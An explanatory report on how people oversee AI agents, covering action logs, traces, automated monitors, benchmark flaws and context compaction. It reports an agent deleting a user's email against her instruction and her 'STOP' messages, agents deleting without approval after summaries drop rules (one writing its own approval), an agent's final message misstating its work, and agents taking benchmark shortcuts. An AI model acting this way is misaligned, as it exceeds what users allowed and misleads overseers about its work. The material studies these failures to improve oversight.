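A more capable model needs less help with browsing or planning, but it still can't know what the user left out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that newer models could already complete and removed one or two details from the instructions, such as which dataset to use. The models could then ask a simulated user who knew the missing details.

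The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts. The tasks come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. All three models scored 100% with full instructions because the researchers chose only tasks that the models could complete that way.

| Model | One detail missing, no user | One detail missing, user available | Two details missing, no user | Two details missing, user available |
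|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |

Being able to ask the user questions doubled Opus 4.5's completion rate when the instructions lacked two details. No model fully made up for the missing details, even though the user had all of them. The experiment measures how much questions help when researchers deliberately remove details, but not how often real instructions have such gaps or whether the answers are worth the interruption.

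Agents also have to notice when information is missing. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models too few. Vague wording could be worse than an omission, because a phrase such as "the file" often led an agent to guess confidently and wrongly. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of agents using professional software such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, let them call in a human expert. They rarely did, even though the best agent completed only 24.4% of tasks that required a full piece of work in one program.

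The kind of help matters too. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 on professional desktop work. Both models did best when the user gave a specific correction, worse when the user interrupted and they had to change their plan, and worst when they had to ask for missing information. The tasks differed across these three situations, which may explain part of the pattern.

### Four kinds of oversight work

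Developers describe similar problems in their daily work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the users worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewees described four kinds of oversight work.

| Kind of work | Example | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
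| Setting limits beforehand | Listing things the agent must never delete | The agent sometimes ignores instructions |
| Planning together | Agreeing on a design before the agent writes code | It is hard to judge how much detail the agent needs |
| Watching | Glancing at the agent's stated reasoning | Corrections midway often fail |
| Reviewing afterwards | Reading the changed code and running tests | Each fix requires another review |

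The developers put a lot of effort into planning because mistakes were hard to fix later. One had left an agent to work on its own and found that it made important technical decisions hours apart that conflicted, so the parts of the project were hard to fit together. This developer now settles the requirements, technical specification and implementation plan before the agent writes any code. Another writes the central lines of code by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly shows that it has misunderstood the point.

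Early steering also saves review time by preventing faults. An agent asked to fix one fault may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to check everything again. These are the developers' own accounts, however, and nobody measured how much time planning saved after subtracting the time it took.

Planning can still go wrong. One developer gave the example of asking an agent for a program that plans a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write code that always stops at T, when the stop should be adjustable. The developers often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance would prevent such mistakes, or when guiding the agent would take more effort than it saved. Several also judged finished work by its plan, which is risky because an agent can depart from the approved plan.

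Most of them rarely watched an agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. One who tried to redirect an agent midway couldn't get it back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) offers a reason corrections can fail even when the agent obeys them. People see only the path the agent proposes, so they have to guess how a different decision would affect later steps.

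Baumann and colleagues found a higher rate of security vulnerabilities in code written almost entirely by agents, which fits the idea that human involvement improves the result. The rate in code that people and agents wrote together was only about a fifth higher than in code written by people alone, although people may have been more involved in writing the code they cared about most.

### Whether supervision erodes skill

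Human help may become less effective as people lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. CowPilot's users could complete 89% of the tasks by themselves, but people who had lost that ability would be less able to help when the agent got stuck.

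Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite doesn't concern agents. It includes an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and older research on automation, such as the supervision of unmanned vehicles. These studies make it plausible that people who stop practising a task get worse at it. They don't show how quickly this happens to someone who supervises an agent, or whether planning and reviewing provide enough practice to prevent it.

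The evidence on agents consists largely of developers' complaints about staying attentive and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Those interviews document shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that code is correct. But the researchers interviewed each developer only once, so the interviews can't show a decline in skill. A developer might take the same shortcut in the first week to save time. The drop in refusals during Anthropic's tester sessions doesn't show a decline in skill either, because tiredness could explain it and a break might reverse it.

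Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but not why people would fail to learn how to supervise them. Their proposed remedies include regular practice without AI and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Repeating the planted-error test over several months, with a comparison group that kept doing the work by hand, would also test whether people adapt.

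### When help costs more than it adds

CowPilot's figures allow a rough comparison between helping an agent during a task and redoing its failures by hand afterward. GPT-4o failed 52% of tasks when working alone. If people redid those tasks at their usual success rate and in their usual number of steps, about 94% of all tasks would get done, with an average of 5.2 human steps per task. When people helped during the task, 95% got done with an average of 1.14 human steps. Helping was therefore efficient with that agent, provided that saving about four steps per task was worth the time spent watching.

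Watching an agent work becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. If an agent fails only 5% of its tasks, a person has to watch 20 on average to rescue one, and redoing that one by hand would take about ten steps. Checking the finished work would probably be a better use of the person's time, unless a failure could do damage that redoing the task wouldn't repair.

People can spend less effort on oversight by watching selectively. On WebVoyager, another set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's median running time was 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. Some of the interviewed developers already treated an unusually long run as a warning sign. The harness could also predict when a person will want to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) added such predictions to a web agent, and users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an existing collaborative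 agent. That result is preliminary and measures only users' opinions, and they may have rated the new agent higher partly because they tried it second.

Help that supplies missing information should stay useful for longer, since a more skilled agent still won't know where a family lives or how much it wants to spend. It also takes little time and effort if the agent asks before doing work based on a wrong guess. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted more clarifying questions when their instructions were incomplete, and two wanted the agent to ask all its questions at once.

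## Finding an agent's errors from its action log

When nobody watches an agent work, its owner has to look for mistakes afterwards, mainly in the action log. This is an invented extract from the log of an agent tidying a desktop.

| Time | Recorded event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:15 | List the desktop | 212 files, 6 folders |
| 10:02:31 | Compare file names in "Photos" and "Photos old" | All 1,904 names match |
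| 10:02:58 | Ask the owner: delete duplicate folder "Photos old"? | Approved |
| 10:03:02 | Delete "Photos old" | 1,904 files removed |
| 10:03:20 | Final message to the owner | "I removed only duplicates." |

The mistake is in the second row. The agent compared the files' names but not their contents, and cameras reuse names such as IMG_0001, so the two folders may have held different photographs. The log contains everything needed to find the error, but a reader who doesn't know how cameras number files would probably miss it.

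The owner could have prevented the deletion by reading the second row before giving approval. Afterwards, the owner can still use the log to find out why the photographs are gone. The developer can also use it to improve the agent, for example by making the harness compare files' contents before marking one as a duplicate. Improving an agent usually takes many logs, because the developer can't tell from a single run whether a mistake is common.

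Real logs are often less complete than this one. According to Shah and Kathrotia, when researchers replayed existing agent logs through a monitoring program, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without the approval in the third row, an investigator couldn't tell whether anyone had allowed the agent to delete the folder. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a reader also needs the agent's full instructions, because one set of instructions can allow a step that another forbids.

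An entry's reliability also depends on whether the harness or the model wrote it. The harness recorded the deletion as it happened, but the final message is the model's account of its own work. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

### Whether people find errors in a trace

The part of the log that an interface shows the user is often called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how the way a trace is displayed affects people's ability to find an agent's errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier.

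In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and saw its usual trace of planned steps, actions, summaries and screenshots. Ten of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium-pass task ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the trace listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed it.

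The second study tested three ways to summarise an agent's finished work: a flowchart of its actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary type was used with different tasks, so it may not explain the differences. Participants' reasons are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process but hides mistakes in individual steps.

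The third study compared the ordinary display with an improved checklist linked to the full trace. Each participant judged eight finished tasks, four with each display, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. The table's counts of errors caught are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
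| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors faster with the checklist, but they didn't catch more of them. The two additional correct judgments came from people accepting right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. People who missed an error were more confident with the checklist, perhaps because it showed a green tick for any requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even when the agent had not met it.

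The study had only 12 participants, so the effect on confidence could be much smaller or larger than measured. Participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Still, the results support the researchers' warning that listing and summarising an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability".

### Silent defects

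Some errors leave no warning in the record. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, a fault that the checks did not detect. Participants could read, run and edit the code and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

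Participants readily found the visible faults but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent had to add up the charges on a member's account, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The checks passed, and an action log would have accurately recorded that they passed. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal the error either. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the error at once, because the balance should have been zero.

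The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop was between checking anything at all and checking something relevant. People reran an existing example, or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. So a log entry showing that a person reviewed the work is weak evidence that the review could have found the fault.

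The fix rate rose from 28% in the first round of tasks to 51% in the second, after participants saw how their first three solutions did. They checked about as often as before, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. A visible failure may also have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect is uncertain. If it is real, supervisors of a mostly reliable agent would get few reminders to look closely.

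Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the researchers planted every defect, so the overall 39% shouldn't be taken as a general rate for programmers.

### Automated monitors

A second model can read a log faster than a person and flag the parts that need attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether such monitors can find consequential choices the user was never shown. It has three sets of 100 software examples.

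In the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's specification, and the monitor has to find the code behaviour that the specification no longer covers. In the second, they changed the code's behaviour in ways the existing tests don't detect, like the silent defects above. Both sets give the monitor code and documents to compare. Only the third set, FeedbackTrace, uses logs of agents at work, from coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The monitor receives a session up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. It has to identify the agent's choice that led to the objection and cite the log entries that show it. One such choice was to clean up a session in a way that could delete data the user wanted to keep.

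With the raw log, the eight monitors cited at least one correct entry in 34% to 55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues then gave them a log in which a program had grouped each request with the actions and replies that followed it. The program didn't use a model, and it kept links to the original entries. All eight monitors improved, to between 37% and 61%. They ran with reasoning off or set to low, so they might do better with more computation.

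For three of the monitors, the average share of sessions with a correct citation fell from about 67% for the shortest third of the raw logs to 42% for the longest third.

A monitor can catch most errors by flagging almost everything, so Sun and colleagues also measured false alarms. They used 50 sessions containing a choice the user should have heard about and 50 without one.

| Monitor | Caught, raw log | False alarms, raw log | Caught, organised log | False alarms, organised log |
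|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

In ordinary use, far fewer than half of sessions might contain such a choice. Suppose 50 sessions in 1,000 do. With organised logs, GLM-5.3 would catch 27 of them and raise 152 false alarms, so about one alert in seven would be real. GPT-5.6 Luna would catch 47 but flag about 845 of the 1,000 sessions, which would save a person little reading. People who receive that many false alarms would probably start to ignore the alerts, as they do with permission prompts.

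FeedbackTrace may also make monitors look better than they are, because its examples come only from choices that users noticed and objected to.

Monitors can be useful before an agent reports its results. Sun and colleagues built their method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one, a test of a live connection had passed because the program reused a saved response. Codex disclosed all five problems with the review and none without it. The cases were selected, so this result doesn't show how often a review succeeds. OpenAI also monitors agents' action sequences, and false alarms would matter there in the same way.

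Explaining a known failure is difficult too. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. They propose recording where each piece of information came from and what happened to it before the agent acted. In the desktop example, such a record would connect the deletion to the comparison of names. In their own test of 240 runs with deliberate faults, these records helped locate causes and violations that did not show up in ordinary logs of tool calls.

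### How reading logs changes benchmark scores

Logs can also show that a measure of performance is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer, looks up bookings and follows a written policy. They scored each agent by the share of tasks it would complete correctly in all five of five attempts.

The review began with tasks that almost every agent failed. Two language models read the instructions, log and expected answer for each task and judged whether the agent's work should have counted as correct. People then checked the tasks. The review found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

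Excluding the 25 tasks nearly doubled the average score even though no agent improved, because the two averages imply a score of only about 1.6% on those tasks. If the tasks were faulty, 40.0% is the fairer figure. However, the search started with failures, so it was more likely to find errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

Other researchers looked for shortcuts and found inflated scores. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares the scores agents got through a shortcut with the scores their intended work supports. The shortcut raised the score in all five cases, by 0.447 to 1.00. In one case, agents had found the research papers that the questions came from, and removing access to the answers lowered the score by 0.447. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies four checks to 133 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line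 tasks. Only 29 passes met all four, though failing a check doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed the task.

One objection is that a success counts however the agent achieved it, and that finding an unexpected shortcut is itself a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that found the answer online may fail on a question that nobody has answered yet.

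Logs can also show differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 remaining airline tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. For an airline, resisting that pressure would be part of doing the job well, which fits the component claim.

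Some evidence suggests that logs help developers improve agents as well as measure them. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which tool-use errors accounted for at least half of failed tasks on some benchmarks, and adding missing tools frequently raised performance by over 10%. The added tools produced that gain, but developers learned which ones to add by reading the logs. Unlike a restriction on tools, a log doesn't stop the agent from doing anything, so the trade-off claim applies to it mainly because keeping and reading it takes resources.

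### What logs cost

Text takes little space to store, but screenshots and copies of files take more. Operators may also have to keep records for a long time. Under Shah and Kathrotia's design, if an agent stores something from a session in its long-term memory, the operator has to keep the relevant part of that session for as long as the memory exists, so that people can trace where the memory came from.

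Storing logs for a long time makes privacy harder to protect, because a log can contain every email, password or medical record the agent read. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with coded values and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Kirgis and colleagues recommend anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Both measures limit who can look for errors, as privacy constraints did in Anthropic's autonomy study.

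The operator must also protect the log from the agent. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the agent can't write to the log store, and each record contains a code calculated from the record before it. Changing or deleting a record breaks this chain, which makes the tampering visible. The chain doesn't show whether the agent's actions were sensible, and the log still omits anything the agent did through a channel the harness wasn't logging.

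Reading the log probably takes the most time. Logs in FeedbackTrace average about 54,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is roughly 40,000 words, or nearly three hours of reading at an ordinary pace. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* that some evaluations use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, although much of this may be the same text fed back to the model at each step.

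Model-based scanners built to look for flaws such as leaked answers and broken tools found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a person reading logs at random would have been unlikely to find. The scanners also missed problems, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark, the type of flaw and the model.

Mohl and colleagues calculate how many logs someone must read without finding a flaw before concluding that flaws are rare. If a reader who notices 80% of flaws finds none in about 75 logs, it is fairly safe to conclude that fewer than 5% of logs contain one. A scanner that detects only half of flaws would have to check about 120 logs to support the same conclusion. By the same calculation, the human reader would have to read about 3,700 logs without finding a flaw to rule out one that occurs once in a thousand runs. At three hours a log, that would take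 more than five years of full-time work. An operator may be legally required to keep all those logs, but will have to choose which ones people read, perhaps starting with runs that included an irreversible action.

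## Instructions lost when an agent's context is summarised

An action log can preserve every instruction an agent received while the agent works from a much shorter text. In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email instead. Willison (2026) reproduces the messages she sent it, which begin with a question at 6:00 pm and end with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing delete commands. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was working on and, according to Tom's Hardware, killed its processes.

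Yue says her inbox was large enough to trigger *context compaction*, in which the harness replaces an agent's earlier working text with a summary, and that the summary left out her instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her, and relies on a single news report. Her account is plausible, because researchers have since produced the same kind of failure in experiments. But it doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when she told it to, since she sent those messages after the compaction. The harness may have held new messages back until the agent finished a run of commands, or the model may have read them and carried on. Killing the processes stopped the agent because it didn't depend on the model.

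The same instruction had worked well on what Yue called her "toy inbox". A small inbox never triggers compaction, so her trial couldn't have revealed the problem. People often decide how much to delegate to an agent after a small trial, and here the trial was misleading.

### How compaction works

A language model retains nothing from one step to the next, so the harness resends the conversation before each step, including the user's messages, the agent's replies, and the tool calls and their results. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Some models that can run on personal computers accept about 140,000 tokens, and the newest commercial ones about a million.

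The harness counts the tokens in the conversation. When the count reaches a threshold, usually 90–95% of the context window, the harness interrupts the task and has a model summarise everything so far, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The summariser is normally the same model that is doing the work. The harness then discards the conversation, gives the agent the summary and prompts it to continue. If the window fills again, the next summary condenses the previous one and whatever has happened since. An instruction missing from one summary therefore stays missing unless the user repeats it or the agent can find it elsewhere.

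An instruction to wait for approval is a *side constraint*, a rule about how the agent may do the task that stays in force until the user changes it. It may be a single sentence in a very long conversation. In the tests in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), summaries of conversations of about 100,000 tokens were usually a few hundred tokens long, so they had to omit nearly everything.

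The summariser's instructions tend to favour material other than the user's rules. By default, Anthropic prompts the summariser to include anything that would help the agent continue, such as the current state and the next steps. For Yue's inbox, a good summary under that prompt might list the emails already reviewed and the senders that look like advertisers. The agent could continue without knowing that it needed approval to delete anything. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries drop rules because an agent can continue without them, even though it needs them to continue correctly. A rule that the agent has obeyed may also leave little trace in the conversation, which won't include any deletions if the agent hasn't made any.

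Asking the summariser to keep rules helps only partly. OpenClaw's compaction prompt already has a section for constraints and preferences. Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's prompt with a request to preserve every standing instruction and tested it on long chats. The share of rules that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one summariser and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

### Repeating the inbox case

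Wang and colleagues also turned Yue's case into an experiment. They gave an agent 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

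| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

In 75 sessions, the agent continued from a summary that had dropped the rule, and it deleted something in 28 of them (37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted something in two (8%). Most agents that lost the rule still deleted nothing, perhaps because the summary described the job as making suggestions.

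These percentages are less precise than they look because they come from only 20 separate summaries, five of which kept the rule. The researchers ran the agent 20 times up to compaction, then continued each run five separate times, with a different message each time. The first two rows of the table also compare different parts of the job, and an agent near the end of an inbox may be more likely to delete than one that is still reading. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes. In those rows, restating the rule more than halved the number of sessions with deletions.

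It didn't prevent every unapproved deletion. One agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. The harness in this experiment carried out deletions without a permission prompt. A prompt would have let the user approve or reject each one first, whatever the summary contained.

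### How much of a rule's effect survives

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as "use metric, not imperial" and an instruction to draft emails but never send them. They added each rule to the start of 50 long conversations in each of three settings, compacted the text with various methods, and checked whether the result still stated the rule. On average, it did in 17% of cases.

That average covers very different results. Two of the methods shorten text without writing a summary, and they kept almost none of the rules. Without them, the average is about 23%. The table shows the percentage of rules that survived with four of the six remaining combinations of model and prompt.

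| Summariser and prompt | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 0.0 | 36.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 |

GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but under 7% in chats with the same prompt. The chats were partly artificial because each joined well over 100 separate conversations. A summariser might have mistaken a rule from the first conversation for a leftover from another topic, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session". The other two settings are closer to how people use agents. In another test, no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues.

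Whether a rule appears in the summary is only part of the question. An agent may ignore a rule that survived, or happen to follow one that it lost. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate *effective retention*, the share of a rule's influence on behaviour that remains after compaction:

E = (a − b) / (u − b)

Here *a* is how often the agent follows the rule after compaction, *b* is how often it does what the rule requires with the full conversation when nobody has stated the rule, and *u* is how often it follows the rule when someone restates it right after the summary. A value of 1 means the rule has its full effect, and 0 means it has none.

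Suppose an agent uses metric units in 40% of its answers without being asked, in 90% when the rule comes right after the summary, and in 55% after ordinary compaction. Effective retention is (55 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.3. The 55% alone overstates how much of the rule's effect survived, because it includes the 40% of answers that would have used metric units anyway.

With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt in the tool-use setting, effective retention was 28%. Not all of the shortfall came from compaction, because *u* sets a demanding standard by placing the rule immediately before the test question. In the uncompacted conversation, the rule was about 100,000 tokens back. Agents given that whole conversation chose the compliant answer 65% of the time, compared with 61% after compaction, 46% without the rule and 98% with the rule restated. On this multiple-choice test, the distant rule had therefore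 lost most of its effect before the summary removed it.

Compaction reduced compliance far more when agents could write freely and call tools than when they chose between two printed answers. On six rules tested with free writing and tools, agents complied 73% of the time with the full conversation and 32% after compaction. Agents that had never received the rule complied 28% of the time. This test is closer to real use, so it's probably the better guide to what a user loses.

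### Why benchmark scores can stay level

An operator who checked only completed work might never notice that instructions had been lost. Salle and colleagues ran agents in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on long tasks from three benchmarks. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce a research paper, ProgramBench asks it to rebuild a program without seeing its code, and PostTrainBench asks it to improve a small language model. The researchers varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, which changed how often each agent had to continue from a summary.

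Scores barely changed with the compaction threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. The highest threshold was also well under half of these models' windows, so the experiment didn't test compaction at the point where most harnesses would start it.

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. These rules appear once, in the first message. The summarisation prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, but on average about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

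| Model | Compactions per run, lowest threshold | Compactions per run, highest threshold | Rules missing per summary, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 | 2.73 |

The increase from one missing rule to two may be partly due to which models' runs lasted that long. Runs with ten or more compactions came mostly from the two GPT models, which already dropped more than one rule on average in their first summary. Repeated summarising probably contributes too, since a rule left out of one summary can't be recovered from it later.

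The scores held up because the agent's progress was on disk, so after a compaction it could open its files and see what it had built. The anti-cheating rules were only in the conversation. The scores came from running a test suite on the finished program, so they didn't depend on whether the agent still knew those rules.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, was the exception. Its PaperBench score was about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 0.38 when it started at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with longer windows may have had more training in continuing from a summary, but they can't tell which. They tested only a few tasks, with two runs of each per setting, but the drop is large enough to rule out any general claim that compaction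 doesn't harm performance.

The same pattern appears in users' instructions to agents. Salle and colleagues studied 44 of the real coding sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, and found 269 user instructions that were still in force when the context was summarised. The summaries kept 81% of these instructions overall, but lost 6% of those about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can see evidence of a feature in the code, but nothing there records that the user wanted a certain file left untouched.

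The 81% is compatible with the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests because the two figures describe different kinds of instructions. More than a third of the instructions in the real sessions specified a feature to build, which a summary written to continue the work would naturally include. Wang and colleagues' rules had little to do with the surrounding task and came at the very start of the conversation. For an ordinary coding session, 81% is the better overall estimate, but it is too high for instructions that limit what an agent may do.

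If a summary drops a rule, the agent can take more harmful actions without its completion rate changing, so the user can lose control while the score stays level. Summarising also helps the agent finish long jobs, because it would otherwise run out of context space and stop.

### When a lost rule leads to a violation

Losing a rule matters only if the agent then does something the rule forbids. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether this happens, using seven models and nine tasks. Early in a session, the agent received a rule, such as never to send email outside the company. After more work, the harness compacted the conversation, and the user asked for something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect.

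No agent broke the rule when the whole conversation was available. After compaction, 30% did, ranging from none with GLM-5.1 to 59% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule did what it forbade 47% of the time. A wider set of compacted sessions included some with text meant to make the summariser drop the rule. In this set, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't.

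Chen edited a summary to test whether agents simply do worse with any summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it. Swapping summaries between models also made a large difference. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 47% with its own and 7% with GLM's. An operator who tests only how well a model obeys instructions could therefore miss the main source of failure, which is poor summaries of those instructions.

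Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse requests that break general safety rules even without being instructed to. A safety test that uses only obviously harmful requests would therefore show few violations even if compaction had removed the company's own policies.

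Chen's 30% isn't an estimate for everyday use. The harness required very short summaries. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Every session also ended with a request that went against the rule, which would be unusual in ordinary work.

Salle and colleagues found much weaker evidence of the same effect where nobody had arranged such a request. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where it had kept it. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's ProgramBench violations also came before its first compaction, so compaction can't explain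 them. When the researchers scored rule-breaking runs as zero, scores fell as compactions accumulated, but longer runs also had more time to break a rule.

These results are compatible. The harm from forgetting depends on how often summaries drop the rule, how often the agent then has a chance to break it, and how often it does. Suppose half of sessions lose a rule, one in fifty of those leads to a request that the rule forbids, and the agent complies with 40% of such requests. Then 0.4% of all sessions include a violation caused by forgetting. If each violation costs $5,000, that averages $20 a session. In Yue's case, the agent was almost certain to have a chance to break the rule, because deleting email was the obvious next step in the job she had given it.

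### Keeping rules outside the summary

A harness can store rules separately so that they never pass through the summariser. Wang and colleagues tested this with a small model that checks each incoming user message for standing instructions. The model also receives the agent's previous reply, to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the rules already on its list, to avoid duplicates. After each compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary.

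The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the setting, and agents followed them 93% to 96% of the time. Reading the user's messages took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation. The operator doesn't have to retrain or replace the agent's model or the summariser.

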